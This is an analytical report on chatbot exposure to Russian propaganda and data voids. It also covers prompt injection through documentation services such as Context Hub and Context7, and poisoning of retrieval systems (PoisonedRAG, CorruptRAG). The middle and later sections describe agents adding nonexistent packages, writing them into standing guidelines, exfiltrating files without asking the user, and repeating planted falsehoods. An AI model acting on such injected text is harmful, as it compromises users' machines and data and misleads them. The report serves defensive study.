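NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no useful response in the rest. By contrast, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2025, found that four chatbots supported false claims in 5% of answers and linked to Pravda sites in 8%.

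The two teams asked different kinds of questions. NewsGuard put each claim to each chatbot in three ways, for 450 answers in all. One version asked innocently, another assumed that the claim was true, and the third came from a "malign actor" who wanted the chatbot to produce misinformation and in some cases tried to get around its safeguards. Each style supplied 150 of the answers, so chatbots that obeyed every malign request and made no other errors would also have scored 33%. In fact, some innocent-looking questions got false answers too, but the headline figure still combines cases where users were misled with cases where they asked for misinformation.

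Alyukov and colleagues asked 13 plain yes-or-no questions and requested an explanation and a list of sources. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, with the wording changed. For example, NewsGuard asked chatbots why the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. He had not, since the app was never available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's test gave reasons for the supposed ban.

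Question wording has a measurable effect, but it seems too small to explain the whole gap. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD study, put 300 questions about the war to four chatbots in five languages. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. Citing a source is different from repeating its claims, but if wording affects both similarly, malicious questions would roughly double a rate of 5%, leaving it well below 33%.

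Differences in scoring explain more of the gap. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the false claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. An answer saying that reports of the ban exist but are unverified could therefore fail in the first study and pass in the second. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links in 34 answers, four of which used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, while a third presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports". If we count all 30 as failures, the rate rises from 5% to 12%. Counting answers that repeated a claim cautiously but cited other sites would raise it further, but we can't calculate by how much from the published figures.

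The choice of chatbots also matters. NewsGuard's ten included smaller products such as Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant. It did not publish separate results for each chatbot, so readers cannot tell how the four that Alyukov and colleagues chose did on its test. In Alyukov and colleagues' own test, Microsoft's Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, or 27% of its own answers, while ChatGPT and Google's Gemini never linked to the network. Yet Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, so blocking the network's sites would probably have done little to improve its answers.

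Finally, Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions on 22 April 2025, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. Developers had time to react, and the report's corrections of several of these claims were already online. This may have lowered the later figure, though 14 of the 34 answers with Pravda links were still responses to NewsGuard's five questions.

The 5% rate is a better guide to what people get when they ask a straightforward question, while NewsGuard's figure better reflects how often a chatbot will repeat a claim, with or without a warning, when some users push it to. Neither study shows that chatbots absorbed the network's claims in training. Alyukov and colleagues also describe their study as preliminary, with few questions and a narrow set of topics.

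### Data voids and an invented disease

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links they found to data voids, questions on which few reliable pages exist. All 34 links came from questions about obscure claims that reputable outlets had barely covered. The three questions on well-known stories, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none in 96 answers. The researchers reason that if flooding the web had worked as intended, links to the network would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

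This is good evidence that volume alone does not overwhelm well-covered topics. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because flooding and data voids can work together. According to the paper, the network doesn't seem to aim at gaps, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many gaps by accident. A fabricated story also creates its own void, since reporters don't normally write about things that haven't happened. Until somebody debunks the story, the only pages about it are those that present it as true.

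An experiment that began in 2024 shows how little text is needed in such a case. Researchers invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and posted two fake preprints (papers put online without peer review) about it. They made the papers openly absurd so that anyone who read them properly would know they were fake. Within weeks, chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real condition. A genuine journal article later cited the fake papers, and the journal retracted the article in March 2026.

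The word was new, so a search for it could return almost nothing else, and two papers achieved what millions of Pravda articles had failed to do on well-known stories. The jokes in the preprints may have given little protection because a retrieval system passes on short passages, and a description of symptoms can seem serious even if the absurd part is a page away. The journal article made checking harder, since a reader or an agent would have found a published paper that seemed to confirm the preprints. This was circular citation with a single origin, and the journal's reviewers had not followed the references back to it. The machines were not solely to blame, because people with medical training presumably had the same chance to read the preprints and notice the jokes.

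### What the audits of 2026 found

Studies of newer chatbots have not settled the dispute, but those from 2026 make it clearer what the results depend on. The largest of these supports the lower estimates. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, built software that turns documented propaganda and ordinary news into questions. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), they report putting 6,000 questions to five leading models and collecting nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. Fewer than 10% of the answers matched Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

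The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates disinformation risk on news sites, commissioned tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the French company Mistral's Mistral Large. The questions targeted data voids, in this case claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), both models repeated the claim in about 70% of answers, including answers that repeated it in order to question it. Of the answers that repeated the claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Even these stricter figures are several times the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, so obscure questions are still a serious weakness. Answers to the same question could also vary widely. When Mistral was asked eight times whether Russia had taken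 a village called Volnoye, its answers ranged from finding no evidence of it to stating it as fact.

The think tank Demos got a result between these extremes when it studied how models handle claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda group sanctioned by the European Union. According to the summary in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six supported or strengthened the group's claims, and 52% rebutted them. The remaining 31% used the group's narratives without mentioning where they came from. An auditor who counts only false statements would pass many of those answers, even though users can't tell from them that the narratives are the group's.

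In November 2026, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga published *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study of 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The covert Pravda network supplied only 1% of these citations, while open Russian state media and institutions supplied most of them. This suggests that the argument over Pravda had been partly a distraction.

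These citations appeared at a rate of 20.9% in Russian-language answers about the Swedish election. They didn't increase as the election approached, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take as a sign that the assistants' choice of sources was responsible, not a coordinated campaign. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found hostile sources most often on well-documented topics, which doesn't fit the data-void explanation. That finding and the explanation can both be right, because they may apply to different kinds of content. A false claim about an obscure event needs a void, since a search on a well-covered event would turn up corrections. A slanted source can still be cited on a well-covered event because it gives one more account of things that really happened, and it competes with fewer other accounts in Russian. ISD's study had found little difference between languages, but it didn't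 test Russian.

Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users content from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Access is a separate problem from accuracy, since a chatbot may go against the intent of the sanctions and still describe the outlet accurately.

### Which AI questions are exposed

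The dispute over Pravda is itself a question of AI policy, and its coverage has drifted from the original evidence in a way that would mislead an agent. The American Sunlight Project estimated from a sample that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. In NewsGuard's report this became 3.6 million articles in 2024 that were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", although the audit had caught chatbots citing only 92 different articles. DFRLab then credited NewsGuard with finding that AI tools had incorporated millions of the network's records. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, repeats the one-third figure among its reasons for removing the network's sites from the training data. Nobody in this chain invented anything, and removing the sites may well be sensible. But an agent asked how badly Russia has corrupted chatbots would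 find several respectable documents that agree, and might not notice that they rely on one estimate and one audit.

The parties to this dispute also have interests. In *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*, Sadeghi (2026) says that three independent investigations made the finding credible. Two of them mapped the network, and only NewsGuard's audit tested how ten chatbots handled the network's claims. Sadeghi co-wrote that audit and now works for Alethea, a company that sells early detection of such campaigns. Chatbot developers would prefer a low figure, and the campaign's operators might welcome a high one. These interests don't make any of the figures wrong, but readers of a summary that cites one need to know who produced it and how they counted.

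Other questions about AI differ in how much room they leave for slant. What the EU AI Act says about the 10^25 threshold is settled and widely reproduced, so a slanted article can do little beyond choosing which parts to stress. Many questions that matter to policy are much closer to data voids:

- **Decisions not yet made**, such as whether the Commission will raise the threshold, on which a search mostly returns forecasts.
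- **New proposals.** In the first days after a government publishes a long draft law, the explanations online are likely to come from those with the staff and the motive to write quickly, mainly law firms, trade bodies and campaign groups.
- **Small developers.** If a company has twenty employees and no press coverage, its own website may be the only account of its safety testing.
- **New terms.** Someone who coins a term usually writes the first pages about it. The American Sunlight Project used "LLM grooming" in February 2025, and the criticism by Alyukov and colleagues came out in October. For several months a search for the term would have returned mainly pages by people who thought the danger was real.

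Publishing more reliable pages, which Alyukov and colleagues recommend for data voids, would help with all of these. It would help much less with questions on which informed people disagree, such as how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, whether developers should release their models' weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run a model), or whether training computation is a sensible basis for regulation. Each of these questions has plenty of coverage but no single correct answer. Users need a fair account of the disagreement, and an agent that reads five passages can easily get all five from one side.

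Nearly everyone who writes in detail about AI safety and policy has a stake in it. Developers can be fined under the AI Act, and they know the most about their own models. Consultants and lawyers sell compliance services, so they gain if companies find the rules demanding. Safety organisations raise money and recruit staff by pointing to the danger, and a government may want rules that favour its own industry. An agent that ignored all interested parties would have hardly any experts left to consult. Someone who distrusts only the companies, or only the campaigners, will get a slanted picture.

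Some people openly try to influence what AI systems say. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda for Russia, said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows intent, but the audits above are better evidence of the result. Companies have also begun to write for AI agents. Sadeghi's article for Alethea ends with a notice for people researching the firm with an AI assistant, which gives a knowledge endpoint where agents can ask about products, prices and promotions. Alethea supplies the answers, and the notice describes the answer pages as "safe to cite or share". This is clearly labelled advertising, but an agent that trusted the assurance would be treating a company's description of itself as a reference source. A developer or a campaign group could legally offer its views on AI regulation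 in the same way, and an agent's summary might omit the label.

These examples concern a war, elections and a company's products. They make similar efforts on AI policy likely, given how much money depends on the rules, but we can't tell from them how common such efforts are or whether they work.

### Why slant is hard to score

If an agent says that the EU threshold is 10^26, anyone can check the answer against the law and mark it wrong, and a simple program can do this thousands of times. But if the agent is asked whether the threshold is a good idea, and it accurately reports four objections and one argument in favour, an auditor can't call the answer slanted without saying what a fair answer would contain. A standard of equal space for both sides would have passed the Croatian article on Jasenovac, which gave historians and deniers equal weight. Weighing arguments by how many experts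 hold them would have caught that article, but it works less well for AI policy, where people disagree about who the experts are.

Auditors can measure parts of the problem, but chatbots rank differently on each part. Greene and Shapiro measured whether an answer matched propaganda, whether it gave the Kremlin's view without correction, and whether it cited Kremlin-linked sites. ChatGPT did best on the first, Claude on the second and Gemini on the third, so a single propaganda score would depend on how the auditor weighted the three. The second measure also needs an agreed correction, which is possible for a false claim that Russia captured a village but not for the opinion that the AI Act is too strict.

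An auditor can also avoid deciding what is fair by asking the same questions with and without the suspect sources and comparing the answers. GDI tried this on Claude by blocking 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers before the block and for one afterwards. The number of answers that agreed with the disputed claim hardly changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Perhaps Claude found the same claims on sites that weren't on the list, but 34 pairs are too few to tell. To detect a shift from 50% to 60% of answers favouring one side, with the usual statistical standards, an auditor needs about 390 answers in each condition. A shift of that size would matter in a debate over a law, but most of the small audits would miss it. Even a clear shift would show only that the sources had influence, not that they were bad, because removing good sources also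 changes answers.

Attribution is easier to check, because whether an answer names its source and that source's interest is a matter of fact. It is also worth measuring separately from accuracy. In the Latvian study, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the assistants' answers were generally factual, so most would have passed an accuracy test, but the assistants rarely told voters that a source they cited belonged to a foreign state.

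## Instructions placed in documents that agents trust

Besides slanting text to distort what an AI agent reports, attackers can inject instructions that tell the agent what to do. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports OpenAI's account of the crude first attempts, in which attackers added direct instructions to Wikipedia articles and hoped that agents would follow them. OpenAI compares newer attempts to social engineering, in which con artists trick a company's employees.

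### How a sentence in a document becomes an order

Developers train language models to follow instructions and to rank them by source. Instructions from the company that deploys the model usually outrank the user's, and both outrank text fetched by a tool. Labels in the input mark where each part came from. But the ranking is a tendency the model learned from examples, and no separate program enforces it. A programmer can send a database a command and the data separately, and the database will never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, so a sentence in a fetched page can influence its next step just as the user's request can.

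An agent can't ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow them. A programmer who asks an agent to install a payment library expects it to follow the library's manual. A compliance officer who asks for a draft notification to the European Commission expects the agent to follow the Commission's guidance on what to include. The agent has to work out which of a document's instructions its user would endorse, and the answer depends largely on who wrote them.

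Planted instructions are harder for an agent to guard against when they come from a curated service. An agent has some reason to be wary of a page it finds through a web search, since anyone could have written it. But when a company connects its agent to a service and tells the agent to rely on it, the company is endorsing text that nobody there has read and that the service may have accepted from a stranger.

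*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a case of this trust from September 2026. Researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies, and found 8,265 documentation files of a type written for AI systems. On 120 sites, a file pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and supplied packages that made any machine running them contact the researchers' server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted it, and a few dozen more followed. According to the server's records, coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had been involved.

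The agents followed the companies' own documentation to names that a stranger could claim, though nobody had planted an instruction in those files. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that "agents treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question the documents either. Epoch AI's file for language models serves the same purpose as those files, so its maintainers, like those of any wiki that agents read, have to check where old links lead as well as what new text contains.

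### The Context Hub test

Context Hub is an open-source service that supplies software documentation to coding agents. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, introduced it with the idea that agents could share what they learn. Outside contributors submit documents, the maintainers accept or reject them, and agents fetch the accepted ones on request. It offered more than 1,000 documents soon after launch.

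In March 2026 the developer Mickey Shmueli tested what agents would do with a poisoned document from this service. He maintains LAP, a rival that builds its documentation from official specifications and accepts no community text, so he had an interest in finding fault. He disclosed this in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, which also gives the full results.

Shmueli altered two sets of documentation so that an agent following either one would add a software package that didn't exist. One set was for Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, and the other was for Stripe, a more widely used payment service. He gave each set to three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest) at four effort levels, which control how much a model reasons before acting. He ran each combination of documentation, model and effort level ten times, for a total of 240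 runs. The agents worked in an isolated environment and read the documents from a local copy, so no poisoned text reached the public service. After each run, a script searched the project's files for the package's exact name.

| Model | Set of documents | Added the package to the project | Wrote it into the standing guidelines | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Plaid | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
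| Haiku | Stripe | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Sonnet | Plaid | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Sonnet | Stripe | 14 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Opus | Plaid | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Opus | Stripe | 0 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Haiku added the package every time and never mentioned it as suspicious. Sonnet added it in 35 of 80 runs. In some of those runs it also warned about the package, so a warning didn't reliably mean that Sonnet had left the package out. Sonnet added the package in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort levels and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. That gap is too large to put down to chance, so more effort seems to have helped.

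In 80 runs, Opus never added the package to the project's code or its list of required software, though a true failure rate of nearly 4% could still produce that result. But in 15 of the 40 Stripe runs, Opus wrote the package into the project's standing guidelines, which later agents and developers treat as rules. If a team used Opus for difficult work and Haiku for routine jobs, Opus could therefore record a rule that Haiku would later follow.

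The agents' standing instructions made the attack more likely to succeed, because they told the agents always to look up documentation in Context Hub and follow the setup steps there. Many companies probably configure their agents similarly, but an agent with more cautious instructions might have done better. The difference between the Plaid and Stripe results is hard to interpret. LAP suggests that the fake package seemed more plausible among Stripe's many genuine ones, but acknowledges that the two documents differed in structure. The user's request differed too, and only the Stripe version told the agent to follow the documents.

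The test began with the poisoned document already in place, so it didn't measure how easily one would get past the maintainers. The technology news site The Register, whose report is summarised in SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*, found that they had merged 58 of 97 closed submissions. LAP adds that documentation was often accepted within hours while proposed security fixes waited unreviewed. This suggests a hurried process, but presumably almost all the submissions were honest, so the 60% acceptance rate is weak evidence of how often the maintainers would catch a dishonest one. Shmueli rightly didn't test this, because he would have had to submit one to a service that real programmers use.

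### ContextCrush

A month earlier, researchers had disclosed a similar weakness in Context7, a documentation service from Upstash with more than 8 million downloads. Context7 let the maintainers of a software library add instructions for AI assistants. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, the security firm Noma found that the service passed these on exactly as submitted. In Noma's test, a poisoned entry led an assistant to send confidential configuration files to an outside repository and then delete files on the programmer's machine.

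Noma disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work on it the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that sanitises the instructions and adds other safeguards. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack. Infosecurity Magazine calls it critical, while VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates it as medium, at 6.4 out of 10. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected.

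Context Hub delivered documents, which could contain instructions that the agents reading them didn't expect. Context7, by contrast, had a feature designed to deliver instructions, so Upstash couldn't fix it by removing everything that looked like one. It had to separate harmful instructions from helpful ones. Noma also pointed out that attackers can manipulate the popularity rankings and trust scores that might make a library seem safe.

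### From software packages to policy advice

A poisoned source on AI safety or policy is more likely to skew an agent's recommendations than to give an attacker control of a computer. Most sources on these subjects don't include instructions to install anything, which would be the most direct way to gain that control. An agent comparing three firms that offer safety audits might put one first because of an instruction on a page, or an agent summarising a draft law might leave out the critics. Even a chatbot that can only answer questions is vulnerable. The answer looks ordinary to the user, and every statement in it may be true.

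This harm is also much harder to measure. Shmueli's script could search for a name that did not belong in the project, and a single match proved that the attack had worked. A recommendation contains no such marker, because the agent might have made the same one after reading unpoisoned pages. An evaluator would have to compare hundreds of answers with and without the poisoned page, as with slanted sources.

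The result for standing guidelines applies most directly, because models also write collections such as the Longterm Wiki. If a model copies an injected instruction into a collection's guidelines, that instruction could affect every page the model writes afterwards. Deleting the poisoned page wouldn't help, because the instruction would already be in the guidelines.

These success rates don't carry over to reference sources on AI safety and policy, because a software manual consists largely of steps to follow and Shmueli's agents had been told to follow them. An encyclopedia article about the EU AI Act gives an agent little reason to take instructions from it, so a sentence telling AI systems what to recommend should be easier to recognise as out of place. Legal texts lie somewhere in between. The Act is full of commands, such as the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks, and a compliance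 agent has to understand that these bind the company without treating them as instructions to itself. Outsiders also have fewer ways to insert text into Epoch AI's staff-written database than into a service that takes submissions from anyone.

### Defences against injected instructions

The most obvious defence is to treat fetched text as data, which an agent may quote or summarise but not follow. Labels and training achieve this only some of the time. A stricter design splits the work between two models. In the compliance example, one model would read the web page and could return only the threshold, as a number. Ordinary software would check that it was a number and pass it to a second model, which would write the note without seeing the page. This check would block an order to send an email, but it would not catch a wrong exponent. The design suits questions with short answers. It helps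 much less if the user wants a summary of the arguments over the Act, because the first model must then return free text, which may include the order.

A service can also remove suspicious instructions before it delivers the text, as Upstash now does. This is especially difficult for collections on AI safety, because papers about prompt injection quote examples of it. Deleting the examples would damage the research, so a filter would have to distinguish quotations from commands, which the models themselves sometimes fail to do.

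Limits on what an agent may do are more dependable, because they work even if nobody recognises the attack. Once an agent has read an outside page, its software can withdraw permission to send email, change files or contact new addresses until the task is over. In the Context Hub test, making the guidelines file read-only would have prevented all 15 of Opus's failures. The company in the compliance example could let one agent research the law and write the note, but allow only a separate program that never reads the web to file the notification. Such limits are inconvenient for the many people who want a single agent to do the whole job.

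Such limits also need to cover every channel through which an agent can send data out. SuperAlign, a site that comments on AI security, describes an attack that the firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A poisoned file led the agent to send out private data through a connection allowed by its sandbox, the enclosed environment meant to contain it. The agent didn't ask the user for explicit approval.

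Human approval can stop a harmful step if the person sees what the step really is. In the Context Hub test, none of Haiku's messages mentioned a problem, so someone who read only those messages would have approved all 80 poisoned projects. Looking at the list of required software would have given them a fair chance of noticing an unfamiliar name. Approval works less well for advice, because there is no action to approve. The reader would have to check the reasoning and the sources, which they had hoped to leave to the agent.

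Developers are also having agents ask users for permission less often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that replaces most permission requests with an automatic safety check. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, says this mode has been the default since mid-August 2026. There is a reasonable case for the change, since people who must approve dozens of routine steps a day soon stop reading them. But it makes the agent's safety depend much more on how well the check and the model resist an attack.

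### How well current models resist

Training has improved resistance quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was still easy to attack when it operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% had succeeded by the 200th attempt. A few months later, according to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a more general benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

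Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the document. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so good benchmark results don't rule out a weakness elsewhere.

Small models matter because a company that runs thousands of lookups a day will probably choose a cheap one. In October, Anthropic released a successor to the Haiku that failed all 80 runs in March. The company calls the new model, Haiku 5.5, its most resistant Haiku so far. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it largely matched Anthropic's leading models against attackers who adapted their methods in coding and computer-use tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark it remained weaker than Sonnet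 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when operating graphical screens. An agent that reads wikis as plain text would avoid the weakness with graphical screens. Repeating the Context Hub test would show whether Haiku 5.5 still follows documentation without question, as the older model did.

Attacks through documents deserve separate attention because, in OpenAI's tests, they succeeded far more often than attacks that came directly from the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from an update of 3 August. Direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while attacks hidden in content that the agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had indirect rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

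These percentages can't be combined into a ranking. OpenAI's are averages over attempts, while Gray Swan's 2.0% allows the attacker 15 attempts. A 3.77% success rate would grow to about 44% over 15 attempts if they were independent, but they aren't. At 17.8% per attempt, independent attacks on Opus 4.6 would almost certainly all have succeeded within 200 attempts, but about a fifth never did. In some situations attacks fail however often the attacker tries, while in others they succeed almost at once. The setting matters just as much. VentureBeat reports that no attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. It also reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards. Either the newer model was worse or the attacker was better, and we can't tell which from these two figures alone.

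When an attacker poisons a public reference source, the number of agents that read it matters more than the number of attempts on each one. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned page and the instruction works on 2% of them, it succeeds 200 times, and the attacker doesn't need to care which agents those are. A crude instruction would succeed less often, because the published success rates come from people and programs that work hard to find a weakness.

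### Whether anyone can solve it completely

A perfect score on a security test may mean only that the testers didn't try the right attack. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Heaton reports that Johann Rehberger, an experienced security researcher, then tried a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. His attack contained no order to do anything harmful, so a filter for malicious commands would have found none. The two results can both be correct because the 720 runs measured resistance to the attacks in the test, and Rehberger used a different one.

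Larger public tests reduce this problem because they draw on more people's ideas. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organised an open indirect injection competition at Gray Swan with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies. Human attackers are worth paying for because, according to Anthropic, they consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks. This is a reason for caution about any rate that comes only from an automated attacker, such as OpenAI's 0.05%.

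OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. According to SuperAlign, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that it can be solved within the model, because a model has no firm internal boundary between instructions and data. The best evidence on the other side is Opus 5's result in the browser tests, which suggests that training can make known attacks succeed very rarely. But a low failure rate doesn't show that the model has such a boundary, and Rehberger's attack succeeded against an agent running the same model. Companies would be wise to assume that an occasional instruction will get through, and to decide in advance what an agent that has read outside text can damage.

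## What a model does with a poisoned passage

A passage can also mislead an AI agent by stating something false, even if it contains no instructions. Researchers measure how often this works by adding false passages to a copy of a collection and asking questions of a system that searches it. The attacks succeed almost every time in some experiments and fail most of the time in others. Much of the difference seems to depend on how easily the system can find the true answer.

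### Two conditions for success

A false passage changes an answer only if the system retrieves it and the model then prefers it to the true passages beside it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and their tests suggest that neither is enough alone. The model gave the attacker's answer on 3% of questions when the system always retrieved the attacker's texts but they contained no false claim, and on 2% when the texts supported the false answer but were never retrieved.

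Retrieval systems rank passages by how well they match the question, and a false passage can match as well as a true one. Getting a small edit to an established page retrieved takes little extra effort, because the page already ranks well for questions on its subject, while a new page has to outrank existing ones. Whether the model then repeats the false claim depends on what else it sees. If an agent retrieves one passage that gives the EU AI Act's threshold as 10^26 and four that give it as 10^25, it has good reason to accept the figure in the four.

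The usual measure of whether both conditions hold is the attack success rate. Suppose researchers pick 100 questions, choose a wrong answer for each, and poison the collection to promote those answers. If the system then gives the chosen wrong answer to 60 questions, the right answer to 30, and some other reply to 10, the rate is 60%. Some researchers leave out questions that the system got wrong before the poisoning. If it had answered 90 correctly, and 50 of the 60 successes were among those 90, the rate would be 50/90, or about 56%.

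An attack's overall success rate is roughly the rate at which the system retrieves the poisoned passage multiplied by the rate at which it then gives the attacker's answer. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested a simple system that retrieved a plainly written false passage for about 61.5% of questions. When it had retrieved the passage, it gave the attacker's answer 52.1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 32%, close to the measured overall rate of 32.8%.

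The measured success rate also depends on the scoring rule. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared in the reply, so a reply that mentioned the answer only to reject it could count. They checked some replies by hand and got similar figures. But in one of Korn's tests, the attacker's answer appeared in about 92% of replies, while a stricter rule gave a success rate of 83%.

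### From five false passages to one

Zou and colleagues used a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. They added five false passages for each of 100 questions, and the system retrieved the five best matches for each question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions, and the seven other models they tried each did so for at least 88%. Collections of 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages gave similar results. A large collection therefore offers little protection, because the false passages have to outrank only the few that match the question.

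This was an easy case, though, because the system had room for five passages and the attacker supplied five. On average, about 4.8 of the five passages given to the model were false, so they rarely conflicted. A model that answers from five agreeing passages is working as its designers intended. When the researchers had the system retrieve 50 passages, about a tenth of them false, the attack's success rate on one collection fell to 41%. That is a large drop, but the rate is still high given how few of the passages were false.

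The damage was also narrow. The false passages changed none of the answers to 1,000 questions that the researchers had not targeted. A maintainer who tested a poisoned source with a random sample of questions would probably find nothing wrong.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allowed the attacker only one false passage per question, again with five passages retrieved. The earlier attack succeeded on 52% to 69% of the Wikipedia questions, depending on the model, while their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 85% to 97%. The system retrieved the false passage almost every time for both attacks, so the improvement came from the generation condition: models were much more likely to base their answers on the false passage when it came from CorruptRAG.

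When one of the top five passages is false, the other four rarely all contain the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues had a model examine the results for 50 questions without any poisoning. For most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. The others were presumably on the right topic without answering the question, so a false passage often competed with only one or two that did answer it. Retrieving up to 30 passages made little difference to CorruptRAG, perhaps because passages further down the ranking are less likely to contain the answer.

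### The same false passage in four designs

Both teams mostly tested systems that search once and answer once. Zou and colleagues also tested a basic agent that could search repeatedly, and their attack succeeded against it on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three collections. These results suggested that the system's design matters, but the test didn't isolate the reason.

Korn compared four designs using the same small model, GPT-5-mini, with one false passage for each of 921 questions. For every question, an ordinary search of the clean collection returned a correct passage among the top ten. In plain retrieval, the model reads the top ten passages and answers. In the agentic design, the model chooses what to search for and when to stop. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and argue over several rounds, and another copy writes the answer. In the recursive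 design, the model collects every passage from the relevant articles, typically about 2,600, and writes small programs to sort and compare them.

Korn tested each design with two kinds of false passage, both supporting the same wrong answer. One was a version of CorruptRAG, written to persuade. The other was a plain encyclopedia-style statement of the falsehood, much like an honest mistake. The success rates below cover only questions that the design answered correctly before the poisoning. The rates for the plain passage also exclude cases where the design didn't retrieve it.

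| Design | Correct before poisoning | Success of persuasive passage | Success of plain passage | Wrong answers with persuasive passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 92.0% | 81.9% | 49.3% | 668 of 921 |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 43.8% | 14.9% | 270 of 921 |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 44.7% | 14 of 921 |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% | 269 of 921 |

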